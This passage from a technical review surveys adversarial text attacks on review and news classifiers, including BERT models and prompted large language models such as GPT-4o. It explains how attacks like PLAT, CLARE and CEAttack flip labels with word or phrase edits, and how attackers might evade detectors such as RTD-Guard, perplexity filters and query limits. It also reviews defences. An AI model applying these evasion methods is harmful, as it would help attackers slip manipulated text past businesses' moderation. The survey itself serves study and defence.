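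CLARE can also change a prediction by inserting words. Another Yelp customer praised a noodle soup because it "doesn't just taste like hot water with beef and noodles". CLARE inserted "bland" after "taste" and "awfully" before "fast" elsewhere in the review, and the prediction became negative. A careful reader would probably still take the review as praise. TextFooler's attack on the same sentence produced "torrid waters with slaughter and salads", which doesn't read like something a customer would write.

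### High similarity scores for the wrong words

All three attacks use a similarity score to limit changes in meaning, but the score is poorly suited to catching a reversed meaning. The encoder compares whole passages, so when one word out of fifteen changes, the other fourteen still match. Words with opposite meanings also tend to have similar vectors. Insertion keeps every original word in order, so it scores well almost regardless of what it adds. This is why BAE-I had the highest similarity scores of the four BAE versions.

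Garg and Ramakrishnan asked three people to label original and attacked texts from three collections. The readers chose the correct label for 90% to 96% of the originals, 84% to 85% of BAE-R's texts and 79% to 84% of BAE-R+I's. In every collection, they labelled BAE-R+I's texts less accurately than BAE-R's, although BAE-R+I's had higher similarity scores.

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined single substitutions from four attacks. They showed people 100 changes per attack in context, with the changed word highlighted, and asked whether each change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), where 5 meant "somewhat agree". They also measured each attack's success on short Yelp reviews, first with its usual settings and then also requiring a cosine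 similarity of at least 0.5 between a word and its substitute in the counter-fitted vectors.

| Attack | Minimum sentence similarity | Average rating | Changes rated above 5 | Success rate | Success with word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | None | 2.70 | 13% | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% | 93.5% | 49.5% |
| BAE | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% | 31.5% | 0.4% |

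BAE had the strictest similarity threshold and the worst ratings. When its substitutes also had to resemble the original words, it almost never succeeded. TextFooler's success rate is the same in both columns because it already follows this requirement. Across the four attacks combined, substitutions with higher sentence scores tended to get better ratings, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a substitute means the same as the original word.

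Most attacks change several words, and one bad substitution is enough to spoil the text. Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of successful attacks in which every change is acceptable:

share = Σ p(i) × qⁱ,

where p(i) is the fraction of attacks that change i words and q is the fraction of single changes that people accept. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack that changes three words has a probability of 0.24³, or 1.4%, of being acceptable throughout. Averaged over attacks of all lengths, the estimate was about 4% for TextFooler, below 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The formula assumes that the changes are independent, which they aren't, though Hauser and colleagues argue that it errs on the generous side.

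These estimates seem hard to reconcile with Garg and Ramakrishnan's finding that readers still labelled about 85% of BAE-R's texts correctly. The results differ partly because Hauser and colleagues asked about meaning, while Garg and Ramakrishnan asked only for the label. The two studies may also have used different versions of BAE. Garg and Ramakrishnan filtered out antonyms, but Hauser and colleagues list only the sentence threshold as a constraint on BAE.

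The evidence on labels is less clear than the evidence on fluency. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's test, readers gave the original label more often to BAE-R's text than to TextFooler's. When Li, Zhang and colleagues had people label attacked news stories, they chose the correct topic 68% of the time for CLARE and 70% for TextFooler, too small a difference to separate the two. But the same judges preferred CLARE's version for fluency almost five times as often as TextFooler's. Fluent text makes a changed label harder to notice, since a reader who sees only "the food was bad" has no reason to suspect an edit.

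Attacks that don't use a language model can also reverse a text's meaning. In a negative text from *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, the IGA attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". Workers who labelled 5,581 attacked texts for sentiment or abuse agreed with the original label on 65% to 69% of them, depending on the victim classifier.

### Recognising words that a machine filled in

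Since these substitutes are fluent and often common, detectors based on perplexity or word frequency have little to go on. A more promising approach uses a model that has already learned to recognise machine-filled words. ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, learned language in this way. During its training, one network, the generator, filled in hidden words, typically 15% of the text. A second network, the discriminator, received the completed text and estimated for each token whether it was original or a replacement. Its training loss was

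loss = −Σ log p(correct verdict on token i).

BAE's replacement step closely resembles what the generator does, except that BAE chooses the position and the word to fool a classifier. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA's discriminator as a detector without any further training. RTD-Guard has four steps:

1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
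2. The program masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, producing a second version of the text, xᵐ.
3. It submits both versions to the victim classifier. If c is the label predicted for the incoming text x, the score is S = (F_c(x) − F_c(xᵐ))².
4. It flags the text if S exceeds a threshold, normally 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the classifier's confidence.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an attack on a news story about an email scam changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The predicted topic changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked "hoax", "battalion" and most of "leiter", along with an unaltered "chief" earlier in the story. The prediction returned to science and technology at 0.96, so the confidence for world news was at most 0.04. The score is therefore at least (0.54 − 0.04)² =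 0.25, well above the threshold.

Masking the tokens that look most out of place should not change the classifier's prediction for an unaltered review, because those tokens tend to be names and rare terms, which can usually be removed without changing the opinion. A detector that masks the words most important to the prediction has more trouble with unaltered reviews, because it masks the words that express the opinion.

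RTD-Guard needs only the classifier's output probabilities from two queries per text. It needs no training on examples of attacks, though Zhu and colleagues chose its threshold on a validation set. It took 35 seconds to process 2,444 news stories, about four times as long as the classifier alone. A detector that deletes each word in turn took 384 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues tested it on the collection of attacks on BERT that Yoo and colleagues had assembled. The table gives recall on IMDB and Yelp with the false-positive rate fixed at 10%:

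| Attack | GPT-2 perplexity | FGWS (word frequency) | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 43.9% / 39.8% | 84.6% / 84.7% | 98.5% / 99.1% |
| PWWS | 33.3% / 37.6% | 88.2% / 88.9% | 98.1% / 97.6% |
| BAE | 23.7% / 17.8% | 62.1% / 62.4% | 98.0% / 98.9% |
| Adjusted TextFooler | 24.6% / 13.9% | 72.6% / 79.7% | 96.3% / 100% |

Flagging texts at random would catch 10%, so perplexity is of little use against BAE or the adjusted TextFooler. RTD-Guard caught BAE's edits about as often as TextFooler's, with F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.97 on both sets of reviews. On IMDB, a detector with access to the classifier's internals did better than RTD-Guard against the adjusted TextFooler, catching 98.7% of its edits.

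As with FGWS, most alarms would still be false if attacks were rare, because the false-positive rate is 10%. The method may also work less well on short reviews. Zhu and colleagues tested it on IMDB and Yelp reviews with a median length of more than 150 words, but not on reviews as short as those on Rotten Tomatoes. Five masks would cover a quarter of a typical Rotten Tomatoes review, and might well hide the opinion in an unaltered one.

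The tests of ELECTRA's discriminator didn't include BERT-Attack or CLARE either. CLARE's merge operation could be hard to detect when it only drops a word, because no replaced token remains for the discriminator to find. The attacker in these tests consults only the classifier, but an attacker could also run the discriminator, which is publicly available, and reject any substitute that it marks as suspicious. The discriminator works only for the language it was trained on, so a business with reviews in several languages would need a suitable model for each.

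## Rewritten phrases: PLAT

CLARE can insert and merge words, but each edit puts only one word into a gap. A phrase-level attack can insert and remove several words at once. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such attack, PLAT. Two earlier attacks also rewrote phrases, one partly by hand and the other with paraphrasing programs.

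### Phrase edits before PLAT

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, began by listing the words and phrases that most influenced a classifier across its training data. For negative product reviews, the list included "not", "problem" and "slow". They then worked such phrases into texts with the opposite label, and reworded or removed phrases that supported the correct one. Each of these edits flipped a prediction:

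- In a favourable review of a Spider-Man film, they inserted "boring" to make "any summer blockbuster we had to endure last boring summer". The prediction went from 97.8% positive to 90.2% negative, although the new word criticises the summer and not the film.
- In a complaint about a music player, they added that casual listeners "might think the design is awesome and amazing". The prediction went from 99.7% negative to 87.3% positive.
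- In a favourable product review, "the actual composer is different from the artist" became "the actual composer is not the artist". The prediction went from 83.9% positive to 92.0% negative.

Only the third edit replaces one phrase with another.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether people noticed the changes. They gave 23 students 20 texts each, half of them edited, and asked them to classify each text and mark anything that looked artificially modified. The students classified 94.8% of the edited texts correctly, compared with 94.2% of the originals. They marked 240 places as modified but found only 12 of the 594 real changes (2.0%).

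This is a very low rate, but each text took about 15 minutes and some human judgement to edit. Some of the inserted phrases were invented facts that a reader could hardly question. For example, Liang and colleagues added to an encyclopedia entry about a light aircraft that it had appeared in a romantic film. The attack also used misspellings and deletions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of phrase edits.

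*Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021) presents MAYA, an attack that automates the rewriting. A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, first divides the text into constituents, which range from short phrases to the whole sentence. MAYA runs each constituent through paraphrasing programs, one of which translates it into another language and back. It rejects paraphrases that add grammatical errors and gives priority to those with a high similarity score. It also tries word replacements from BERT and keeps whichever edit lowers the classifier's confidence most.

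On SST-2, MAYA fooled BERT 98.8% of the time, compared with 90.4% for BERT-Attack. When Chen and colleagues restricted it to phrases, its success rate fell to 51.9%, so most of its strength came from combining paraphrases with word replacement. Its edits also transferred better than TextFooler's. Of the texts that fooled BERT, 43.5% also fooled RoBERTa, compared with 20.8% for TextFooler.

Chen and colleagues then trained a second model to imitate MAYA's choices, so that the attacker didn't have to submit every candidate to the victim classifier. This cut the average number of queries from 71 to 18, but the success rate fell to 94.4%.

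### How PLAT rewrites a phrase

MAYA's paraphrasing programs process each phrase without the words around it, so the new phrase may not fit back into the sentence. PLAT removes the phrase and has a language model fill the gap, using the rest of the text as context. It works as follows:

1. A parser finds the noun phrases, verb phrases, adjective phrases and so on. PLAT ignores phrases whose grammatical structure is more than four levels deep, which keeps the edits fairly short.
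2. PLAT hides each phrase in turn and ranks the phrases by how much this lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label.
3. It replaces the highest-ranked phrase with a single gap. BART, a language model that can fill a gap with any number of words, generates 5,000 candidates, each at most three tokens longer than the original phrase.
4. A filter removes candidates that are more typical of another label.
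5. PLAT tries the remaining candidates on the classifier and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability most. If the predicted label hasn't changed, it moves on to the next phrase, up to a maximum of eleven.

The importance score in step 2 is much like TextFooler's:

I(a) = F_y(x) − F_y(x with phrase a hidden),

where x is the text and F_y is again the classifier's probability for the correct label. PLAT hides every word of the phrase behind its own mask here, so the text keeps its length. In step 3 it uses one mask for the whole phrase, which lets the replacement be longer or shorter.

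On Yelp, about 40% of the phrases that PLAT attacked were noun phrases. Adjective phrases made up 17.5% and verb phrases 16.6%.

### A filter for the label

Most of the earlier attacks use a similarity score to limit changes in meaning, but words that reverse an opinion often pass this check. PLAT uses a filter instead of a similarity score, which estimates whether a candidate phrase belongs in a review with the original label.

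Lei and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model to fill in hidden words in reviews, with each review's label placed at the front. The model can estimate how likely a word is in a positive review and in a negative one. A favourable review may contain a complaint, so they split the training reviews into sentences and kept only the sentences to which a classifier gave the review's label with more than 99% confidence.

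Let b be a candidate phrase made up of the tokens z₁, z₂, …, zₘ. Its likelihood under label y is

L(b, y) = P_y(z₁ | rest) × P_y(z₂ | rest) × … × P_y(zₘ | rest),

where P_y is the model's probability for a token when the label is y, and "rest" is the edited sentence with only that token hidden. The filter compares this with the highest likelihood under any other label:

R(b, y) = L(b, y) ÷ max L(b, y′), over all labels y′ other than y.

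PLAT keeps the candidate if R is at least the threshold δ. Lei and colleagues set δ to 1, so the phrase must be at least as likely under the original label as under any other. Longer phrases have smaller likelihoods because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by another probability, but this affects both the numerator and the denominator of R.

Here is how the filter might work on the complaint "The quality of the food has ___ over the past year". The probabilities are invented.

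| Candidate | Likelihood if negative | Likelihood if positive | Ratio R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steadily declined | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 | 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 | 5 | Kept |
| steadily improved | 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002 | 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 | 0.05 | Rejected |
| barely changed | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 | 1 | Kept |

The filter doesn't compare the candidate with the phrase it replaces, so a neutral phrase can replace a complaint, as in the last row. A stricter threshold would remove such candidates, but Lei and colleagues found that raising it can lower the success rate and make the text worse.

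The PLAT paper tested the filter indirectly by training classifiers on PLAT's edited Yelp reviews, each with its original label. If an edit had changed a review's sentiment, that label would be wrong, and training on it should lower the classifier's accuracy. Classifiers trained only on edited reviews reached an accuracy of 88.8% with the filter and 87.3% without it. This suggests the filter has a small benefit, but the paper didn't have people compare edits made with and without it.

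### The food that "plummeted"

Lei and colleagues show four attacks on the same negative Yelp review. Each one changed BERT's prediction to positive:

| Version | "The quality of the food has …" |
|---|---|
| Original | … really plummeted over the past year. |
| TextFooler | … really engulfed over the past year. |
| CLARE | … really soared over the past year. |
| MAYA | … really last year was a big one for the fall. |
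| PLAT | … also somewhat plummeted over the past year. |

All five versions go on to say that the customer used to love the clam chowder but that it is "watery and gross".

PLAT's version is clearly still a complaint, though "somewhat" makes it milder. The first sentence of TextFooler's version makes no sense, but the remark about the chowder leaves little doubt about the customer's opinion. The same is true of MAYA's version, where a paraphrase of "plummeted over the past year" has become a separate clause that doesn't fit the sentence.

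CLARE's version is the hardest to judge. Its first sentence is fluent praise and its second is a complaint. Many readers would probably still call the review negative because "gross" is a strong word, but positive is also a defensible label, so this is the weakest of the four by the definition of an adversarial example.

The other published examples are similar. In a favourable review that begins "I love this place", TextFooler changed "love" to "aime", CLARE to "hate" and MAYA to "know". PLAT rewrote the sentence as "I can't recommend Aptopia enough". In another review, PLAT changed "Excellent food at this out of the way place" to "I had nothing but fun at this out of the way place".

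Both of PLAT's versions are still praise, but their meaning has changed. One invents a name for the restaurant and the other no longer mentions the food. The attack may fool the classifier because "can't recommend" and "nothing" often appear in complaints, and the words that turn them into praise come later. Such wording can be ambiguous. In the questionnaire Lei and colleagues gave their raters, one edited review begins "I can't recommend Tacos too much", which could be high praise or a warning.

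### Results on Yelp

Lei and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The Yelp reviews averaged 130 words, and the BERT classifier was 91.8% accurate before the attack. For comparison, they included StyleAdv, a sentence-level attack that rewrites the whole text in a style such as poetry or tweets.

| Attack | Success rate | Edit distance | Perplexity (originals: 51.5) | Added grammar errors per review |
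|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5% | 0.11 | 101.1 | 0.73 |
| CLARE | 97.3% | 0.07 | 65.2 | 0.08 |
| MAYA | 97.0% | 0.43 | 78.9 | 5.23 |
| StyleAdv | 90.1% | 0.96 | 132.0 | −0.64 |
| PLAT | 98.4% | 0.17 | 56.8 | 0.33 |

Edit distance here is measured in whole words and divided by the length of the text. In an average review, it corresponds to about 9 words for CLARE, 14 for TextFooler, 22 for PLAT and 56 for MAYA.

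PLAT's texts are the most fluent as measured by perplexity, which is only 10% above that of the originals. But PLAT changes more than twice as many words as CLARE and adds more grammatical errors. The success rates on Yelp are too close to show much about the effect of edit size. The gap is wider on news stories, where TextFooler succeeds 65.5% of the time, CLARE 68.0% and PLAT 95.7%.

The figures also depend on the setup. CLARE's success rate here is about 18 points higher than in the Yelp test by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

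MAYA's grammar score is puzzling. Lei and colleagues write that MAYA places no restrictions on its paraphrases, but Chen and colleagues describe a grammar check and a preference for similar meanings. Chen and colleagues also found that MAYA reduced the number of errors by about 4% on SST-2 with BERT. Both groups counted errors with LanguageTool. Yelp reviews are about six times as long as SST-2 sentences, so they can contain more errors, but capitalization may also affect the score. In Lei and colleagues' examples, MAYA's versions of news stories contain "jupiter" and "ganymede" in lower case, which a proofreading program may count as errors.

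### What the raters said

Lei and colleagues then had 60 volunteers judge 100 successful attacks on Yelp from each of PLAT, CLARE and MAYA, with six answers per attack. The volunteers said the original sentiment survived in 77.1% of PLAT's texts, 53.5% of MAYA's and 49.8% of CLARE's. But they said the meaning survived in only 39.8% of PLAT's texts, 33.3% of CLARE's and below 40% of MAYA's.

These results fit the design of the filter, which checks for the original label but not the original meaning. PLAT preserves the customer's overall opinion much more often than the details of the review. That may be enough for an attacker who wants a complaint classified as praise, but not if readers need the facts in the review.

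If the 100 texts are typical, PLAT fools BERT while preserving the sentiment for about 76% of the reviews that BERT classifies correctly (98.4% × 77.1%), compared with about 48% for CLARE. If the edits also had to preserve the meaning, PLAT's figure would fall to at most 39%.

Lei and colleagues asked whether any change reversed the sentiment of the part it modified, rather than asking for the label of the edited review. This test is stricter, because "soared" would fail it even if a reader still took the whole review as a complaint. Label preservation in the usual sense may therefore be higher than these figures, especially for CLARE.

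On fluency and grammar, the raters preferred PLAT's version to CLARE's 33.1% of the time, preferred CLARE's 34.6% of the time, and otherwise rated them equal. So people didn't find PLAT's text better than CLARE's, despite its lower perplexity. They did prefer PLAT's version to MAYA's, by 45% to 26%.

The raters saw each edit in bold next to the original review. Their answers are useful for judging meaning, but not for judging whether a customer who read only the edited review would suspect anything. The student test by Liang and colleagues comes closer to measuring that for phrase edits, although its edits were partly handmade.

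### Is it the phrase or the context?

Lei and colleagues tested the value of rewriting phrases by replacing that step in PLAT with TextFooler's word substitution. On Yelp, perplexity rose from 56.8 to 92.8, and the number of grammar errors the attack added per review rose from 0.33 to 0.68. However, the attack changed fewer words, and edit distance fell from 0.17 to 0.09.

The PLAT paper attributes the difference to the larger range of edits that phrases allow. But PLAT and TextFooler also differ in where their candidates come from. PLAT gets them from BART, a language model that takes the surrounding words into account, while TextFooler gets them from a fixed set of word vectors. A fairer comparison would have limited BART to one word at a time.

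CLARE gives some idea of what such a comparison might show, since it fills gaps with single words chosen in context. Its perplexity on Yelp was 65.2, about three quarters of the way from the word-substitution version of PLAT to the full attack. CLARE differs from PLAT in other ways, including its similarity filter, but the figures suggest that most of the fluency comes from using the context.

Phrase size seems to affect PLAT's success rate more than the perplexity of its output. When Lei and colleagues let PLAT edit only phrases up to two levels deep, it succeeded 27.4% of the time, compared with 98.4% at four levels. Perplexity hardly changed, at 60.6 for two levels and 56.8 for four. Part of the drop in success probably comes from having fewer phrases to attack, not only from the phrases being shorter. Allowing phrases deeper than four levels barely raised the success rate but changed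 more words.

PLAT also needs a lot of candidates:

| Candidates per phrase | Success rate | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.8% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 92.2% | 0.28 |
| 500 | 97.6% | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 98.4% | 0.17 |

This may help explain why MAYA did so poorly when limited to phrases. It got its alternatives from only three paraphrasing programs, and PLAT did even worse with ten candidates per phrase, though on a different dataset.

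PLAT tries every candidate that passes the filter, so a single phrase could require thousands of queries to the classifier, whereas TextFooler averaged 827 for a whole Yelp review. Cutting the number of candidates to 500 would lower the success rate by less than a percentage point, but the attack would change more words. A commercial service could still limit the attack by restricting queries, or by looking for a customer who submits hundreds of nearly identical reviews.

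### A classifier trained to resist word attacks

Lei and colleagues also attacked a BERT classifier trained with TAVAT, a defence against word-level attacks. During training, TAVAT slightly shifts the tokens' vectors in the directions that most increase the model's error, so that the model learns to keep its prediction despite such shifts.

| Attack | Success on ordinary BERT | Success on hardened BERT | Edit distance on hardened BERT |
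|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.5% | 64.2% | 0.23 |
| CLARE | 97.3% | 92.5% | 0.12 |
| MAYA | 97.0% | 98.6% | 0.57 |
| PLAT | 98.4% | 99.2% | 0.28 |

The defence didn't stop PLAT, but it forced the attack to change about 36 words in an average review instead of 22. Perplexity stayed low at 55.7, so the extra edits didn't make the text less fluent.

CLARE changes words and still succeeded 92.5% of the time, so the larger size of phrase edits may not fully explain why training against word edits fails. TextFooler has to find synonyms that pass a similarity test, and it may run out of them on a more resistant model. PLAT has thousands of candidates and no similarity test, so it can keep trying more of them.

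A defender could train on phrase edits instead. *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring* (2024) uses BART in much the same way to generate altered essays, then trains essay-scoring models on them. Essay scoring is a different task, so this doesn't establish how well a sentiment classifier trained this way would resist PLAT.

### What a perplexity filter could catch

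A simple detector could compute the perplexity of every incoming review and flag those above a threshold. Yoo and colleagues tested this on IMDB reviews, with BERT as the victim classifier. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked review has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing would give 50%. The AUC was 76.9% against TextFooler, 71.7% against PWWS and 67.3% against BAE.

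It does poorly partly because perplexity is an average over the whole text. Suppose an attack replaces one token with another that is 1,000 times less probable, and the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same. In a text of n tokens, perplexity then rises by a factor of

1,000^(1/n).

Perplexity would rise by a factor of 1.41 for a review of 20 tokens, but by a factor of only 1.05 for one of 130 tokens, which would raise a perplexity of 51.5 to about 54. Ordinary reviews differ in perplexity by more than this. The short texts in SST-2 have about twice the perplexity of Yelp reviews even before an attack, so a threshold suited to long reviews would flag many unaltered short ones.

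PLAT changes more words than TextFooler but raises the average perplexity of Yelp reviews by only 5.3 points, while TextFooler nearly doubles it by making many substitutions that don't fit. PLAT's texts would therefore be much harder to filter. Most of its edits would probably pass, though the average can hide a few very odd texts that a filter might catch. A filter could also catch some of TextFooler's texts, along with some of MAYA's broken sentences and StyleAdv's imitations of poetry.

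A perplexity filter can detect almost nothing unusual in "also somewhat plummeted" or in "soared", even though "soared" reverses the sentence's meaning. But it might flag an honest customer's typing errors, like the "goodd" in the example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues.

An attacker who knew about the filter could also reject candidates that raise perplexity too much. This would probably hurt PLAT much less than the GPT-2 filter hurt TextFooler, because PLAT starts with thousands of candidates that a language model has already fitted to the context.

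### Other detectors

Lei and colleagues did not run a detector on their attack, and no detection test on PLAT or MAYA appears to have been published, at least up to mid-2024. Detector studies mostly use attacks that change characters or single words. For example, *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) covers PWWS, TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, and the main detection tests in *TextShield* (2023) use four word-level attacks.

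These detectors may struggle with PLAT because of how they work. The word-frequency detector of Mozes and colleagues replaces rare words with common ones, but "also" and "somewhat" are both common. In the PLAT version of the restaurant review, it would be most likely to replace "plummeted", which the customer wrote. RTD-Guard looks for words that a language model filled in, but it masks only five tokens, while PLAT changes about 22 words in an average Yelp review. Five masks might still undo the attack if they hit the most influential words, but this would need to be tested.

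The nearest published experiment tests a defence that tries to disrupt attacks rather than detect them. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) presents AdvFooler, which adds randomness to the classifier's internal representation of a text, so that the confidence scores vary slightly and an attacker who relies on them may choose the wrong edit. In a test with MAYA, the randomness changed which paraphrase looked most damaging. PLAT also chooses its edits by confidence score, so the same defence might hinder it, but a candidate that changes the predicted label outright would still succeed.

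A defender might also be able to use PLAT's filter as a detector. Every phrase PLAT inserts is at least as likely under the original label as under the one the classifier ends up predicting. A program could compute the same likelihood ratio for each phrase in an incoming review and flag reviews whose phrases are more likely under a label other than the predicted one. Lei and colleagues didn't try this, and honest reviews that mix praise with complaints would probably cause false alarms.

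## Large language models as the classifier

Nearly all the victim classifiers so far were BERT, one of its relatives or an older network. A business that sorts reviews today may instead use a large language model, which has billions of parameters, was trained to predict the next token of text, and can follow written instructions. The business can fine-tune the model on labelled reviews, as researchers do with BERT, or prompt it by sending each review with a question such as "Is this positive or negative?"

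### Three attacks on five models

*Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models* (Vitorino, Maia and Praça, 2024) compares word and character edits on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Despite the title, the five models tested were BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet, which all date from 2018 or 2019 and were fine-tuned on film reviews. The study doesn't show how a prompted model would respond to these attacks.

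The attacks were BERT-Attack, which takes replacement words from BERT; ChecklistAttack, which only uses replacements from a predefined list; and TypoAttack, the misspelling attack of Pruthi and colleagues. The percentages are success rates, and the last two rows give the range of averages across the five models.

| | BERT-Attack | ChecklistAttack | TypoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 40% | 50% |
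| RoBERTa | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 30% | 50% |
| ALBERT | 90% | 10% | 80% |
| XLNet | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Words changed | 2.43–3.14 | 1.06–1.15 | 1.58–1.82 |
| Queries | 85–135 | about 2 | 339–381 |

Rotten Tomatoes reviews average about 20 words, so BERT-Attack changed roughly 12% to 16% of the text, TypoAttack 8% or 9%, and ChecklistAttack 5% or 6%.

BERT-Attack was the most effective because it can replace almost any word with whatever BERT predicts, but the altered text sometimes made little sense. In one favourable review, it changed "suspense" to "screenplay" and "tremendous skill" to "most skill", which moved the prediction from 100% positive to 80% negative. TypoAttack changed another prediction from 83% positive to 74% negative by turning "without" into "wlthout".

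Vitorino and colleagues consider character edits more practical for an ordinary user because they change fewer words and people tend to overlook them. They also state in the abstract that the character attack and the more constrained attack needed fewer queries, but their table supports this only for ChecklistAttack. TypoAttack needed about three to four times as many queries as BERT-Attack. Although anyone can type "wlthout", finding a typo that works takes hundreds of attempts.

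The success rates are also rough. All fifteen are multiples of ten, and the paper doesn't give the number of reviews attacked. If each model was tested on only ten, a measured rate of 50% would be compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. TypoAttack's apparently higher success rate on XLNet than on BERT could then be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that a service could temporarily block queries that are suspiciously similar to one another and have security staff examine them. However, an attacker can do most of the searching elsewhere. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, describe a synonym attack that prepares its edits on several stand-in models. It measures how firmly these models support the correct label with

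δ = Σ wₙ × (probability of the correct label − highest probability of any other label),

where wₙ is the weight given to the n-th model. The attack uses several sets of weights, since the attacker doesn't know which stand-in most resembles the target. It first replaces more words than its limit allows, then restores the ones that matter least, and finally submits only the most promising versions. Liu and colleagues report that it beat earlier attacks of this kind on commercial services from Google and Alibaba and on large language models. An attack counts as a success if any one of the submitted versions works.

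### A written answer instead of a decision layer

A BERT classifier ends in a decision layer, which learns from labelled reviews how to convert the text's vector into a score for each label. A prompted model has no such layer. It gives every token a probability of coming next, so its label is in effect the more probable answer:

label = whichever of "positive" and "negative" has the higher p(answer | instruction, review).

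The instruction is part of the input, so its wording can affect the label even when the review stays the same. Evidence from another task suggests that this sensitivity persists in fairly recent models. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether models keep their answer when a user challenges it. Llama 3.3 70B reacted the same way to a prompt and two paraphrases of it only 57% to 63% of the time, and Qwen 3 32B did so 54% to 62% of the time. The test didn't involve classifying reviews, so these figures don't measure how often a sentiment label would change.

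Prompting also changes what the attacker can measure. TextFooler ranks words by how far the correct label's probability falls when each is removed, but many commercial services return only the written answer. An attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether a substitution that leaves it unchanged has brought the model closer to a mistake.

### Asking the model for its confidence

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, get around this by asking the model how sure it is. Their attack, CEAttack, works as follows:

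1. It asks the model for 20 guesses at the review's label, and then for its confidence in each guess, from "Lowest" to "Highest".
2. It converts these answers into points, from 1 for "Lowest" to 5 for "Highest", and adds them up for each label. A label's share of all the points serves as its probability.
3. It chooses up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each, taken from the same counter-fitted vectors that TextFooler uses.
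4. It keeps a substitution if the correct label's estimated probability falls, and stops when the label changes. It rejects any version with a similarity score below 0.84.

Suppose the model makes three "positive" guesses with high confidence (4 points each) and one "negative" guess with medium confidence (3 points). The estimated probability of "positive" is then 12 ÷ 15, or 0.8, ignoring some small constants in the method. If a synonym lowers this to 0.6, the attack keeps the synonym.

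Formento and colleagues compared CEAttack with TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, which receive only the label. Both start by replacing many words, so that the label changes, and then try to make the text more like the original again. In a fourth attack, Self-Fool, the victim model rewrites the review itself. The table gives success rates on SST-2:

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) |
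|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Fool | 2.2% | 3.6% | Not tested |
| TextHoaxer | 8.4% | 16.1% | Not tested |
| SSPAttack | 9.7% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| CEAttack | 19.7% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| CEAttack with a wider search | Not tested | Not tested | 28.4% |

The wider search tried 50 synonyms per word instead of 20, could change ten words, and ranked the words by deleting each in turn. It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 95% to 68%. That version of GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and the figure may not apply to the much more capable models OpenAI has released since.

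These rates are far below the 85% to 95% that synonym attacks typically reached against BERT, but only part of the difference is due to the model. CEAttack changes at most five words and can only estimate the model's probabilities. When Formento and colleagues ranked the words instead of choosing them at random, CEAttack's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 19.7% to 28.3%. In a smaller test with 50 synonyms per word, it reached 32.6%. BERT also looked fairly robust once Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints. A fair comparison would run the same attack with the same constraints on both kinds of model.

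The low rates also include some poor edits, because Formento and colleagues count any change of label as a success if the similarity score is high enough. In a favourable review, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama 3 changed its label to negative. When the attack continued past this point, it replaced "fanciful touches" with "awesome touches", and the estimated probability of "negative" rose from 0.78 to 0.94, although the new word is praise. A reader would probably find the sentence strange but still favourable. On average, successful attacks on Llama 3 raised perplexity from 70 to 111.

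The model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. Most of the tests used a temperature close to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. At a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness, CEAttack's success rate on Llama 3 rose to 35.8%. Some of these successes may be on reviews that the model would have classified inconsistently even without an edit. But SSPAttack's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.4%, so randomness can also hinder an attack. Changing the prompt had a smaller effect. With a prompt for one guess and a numerical confidence, the attack succeeded 16.7% of the time.

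### Does fine-tuning help?

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B, both with a prompt alone and after fine-tuning, and on Gemma 3 with a prompt alone. The prompted models were highly vulnerable to synonym edits, and the fine-tuned model was more robust. If a decision layer were the weak point, the prompted models should have been harder to fool.

Their attack sees only the label and may make only 100 queries. It looks for a small set of words that holds the prediction in place. For each candidate set S, it keeps those words, changes others at random and estimates

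p(S) = share of the changed texts that keep the original label.

In the Rotten Tomatoes phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone did not reliably preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. By looking for such sets, the attack can find words that matter together, which TextFooler may miss because it scores each word separately. The attack then replaces the words in the set with synonyms.

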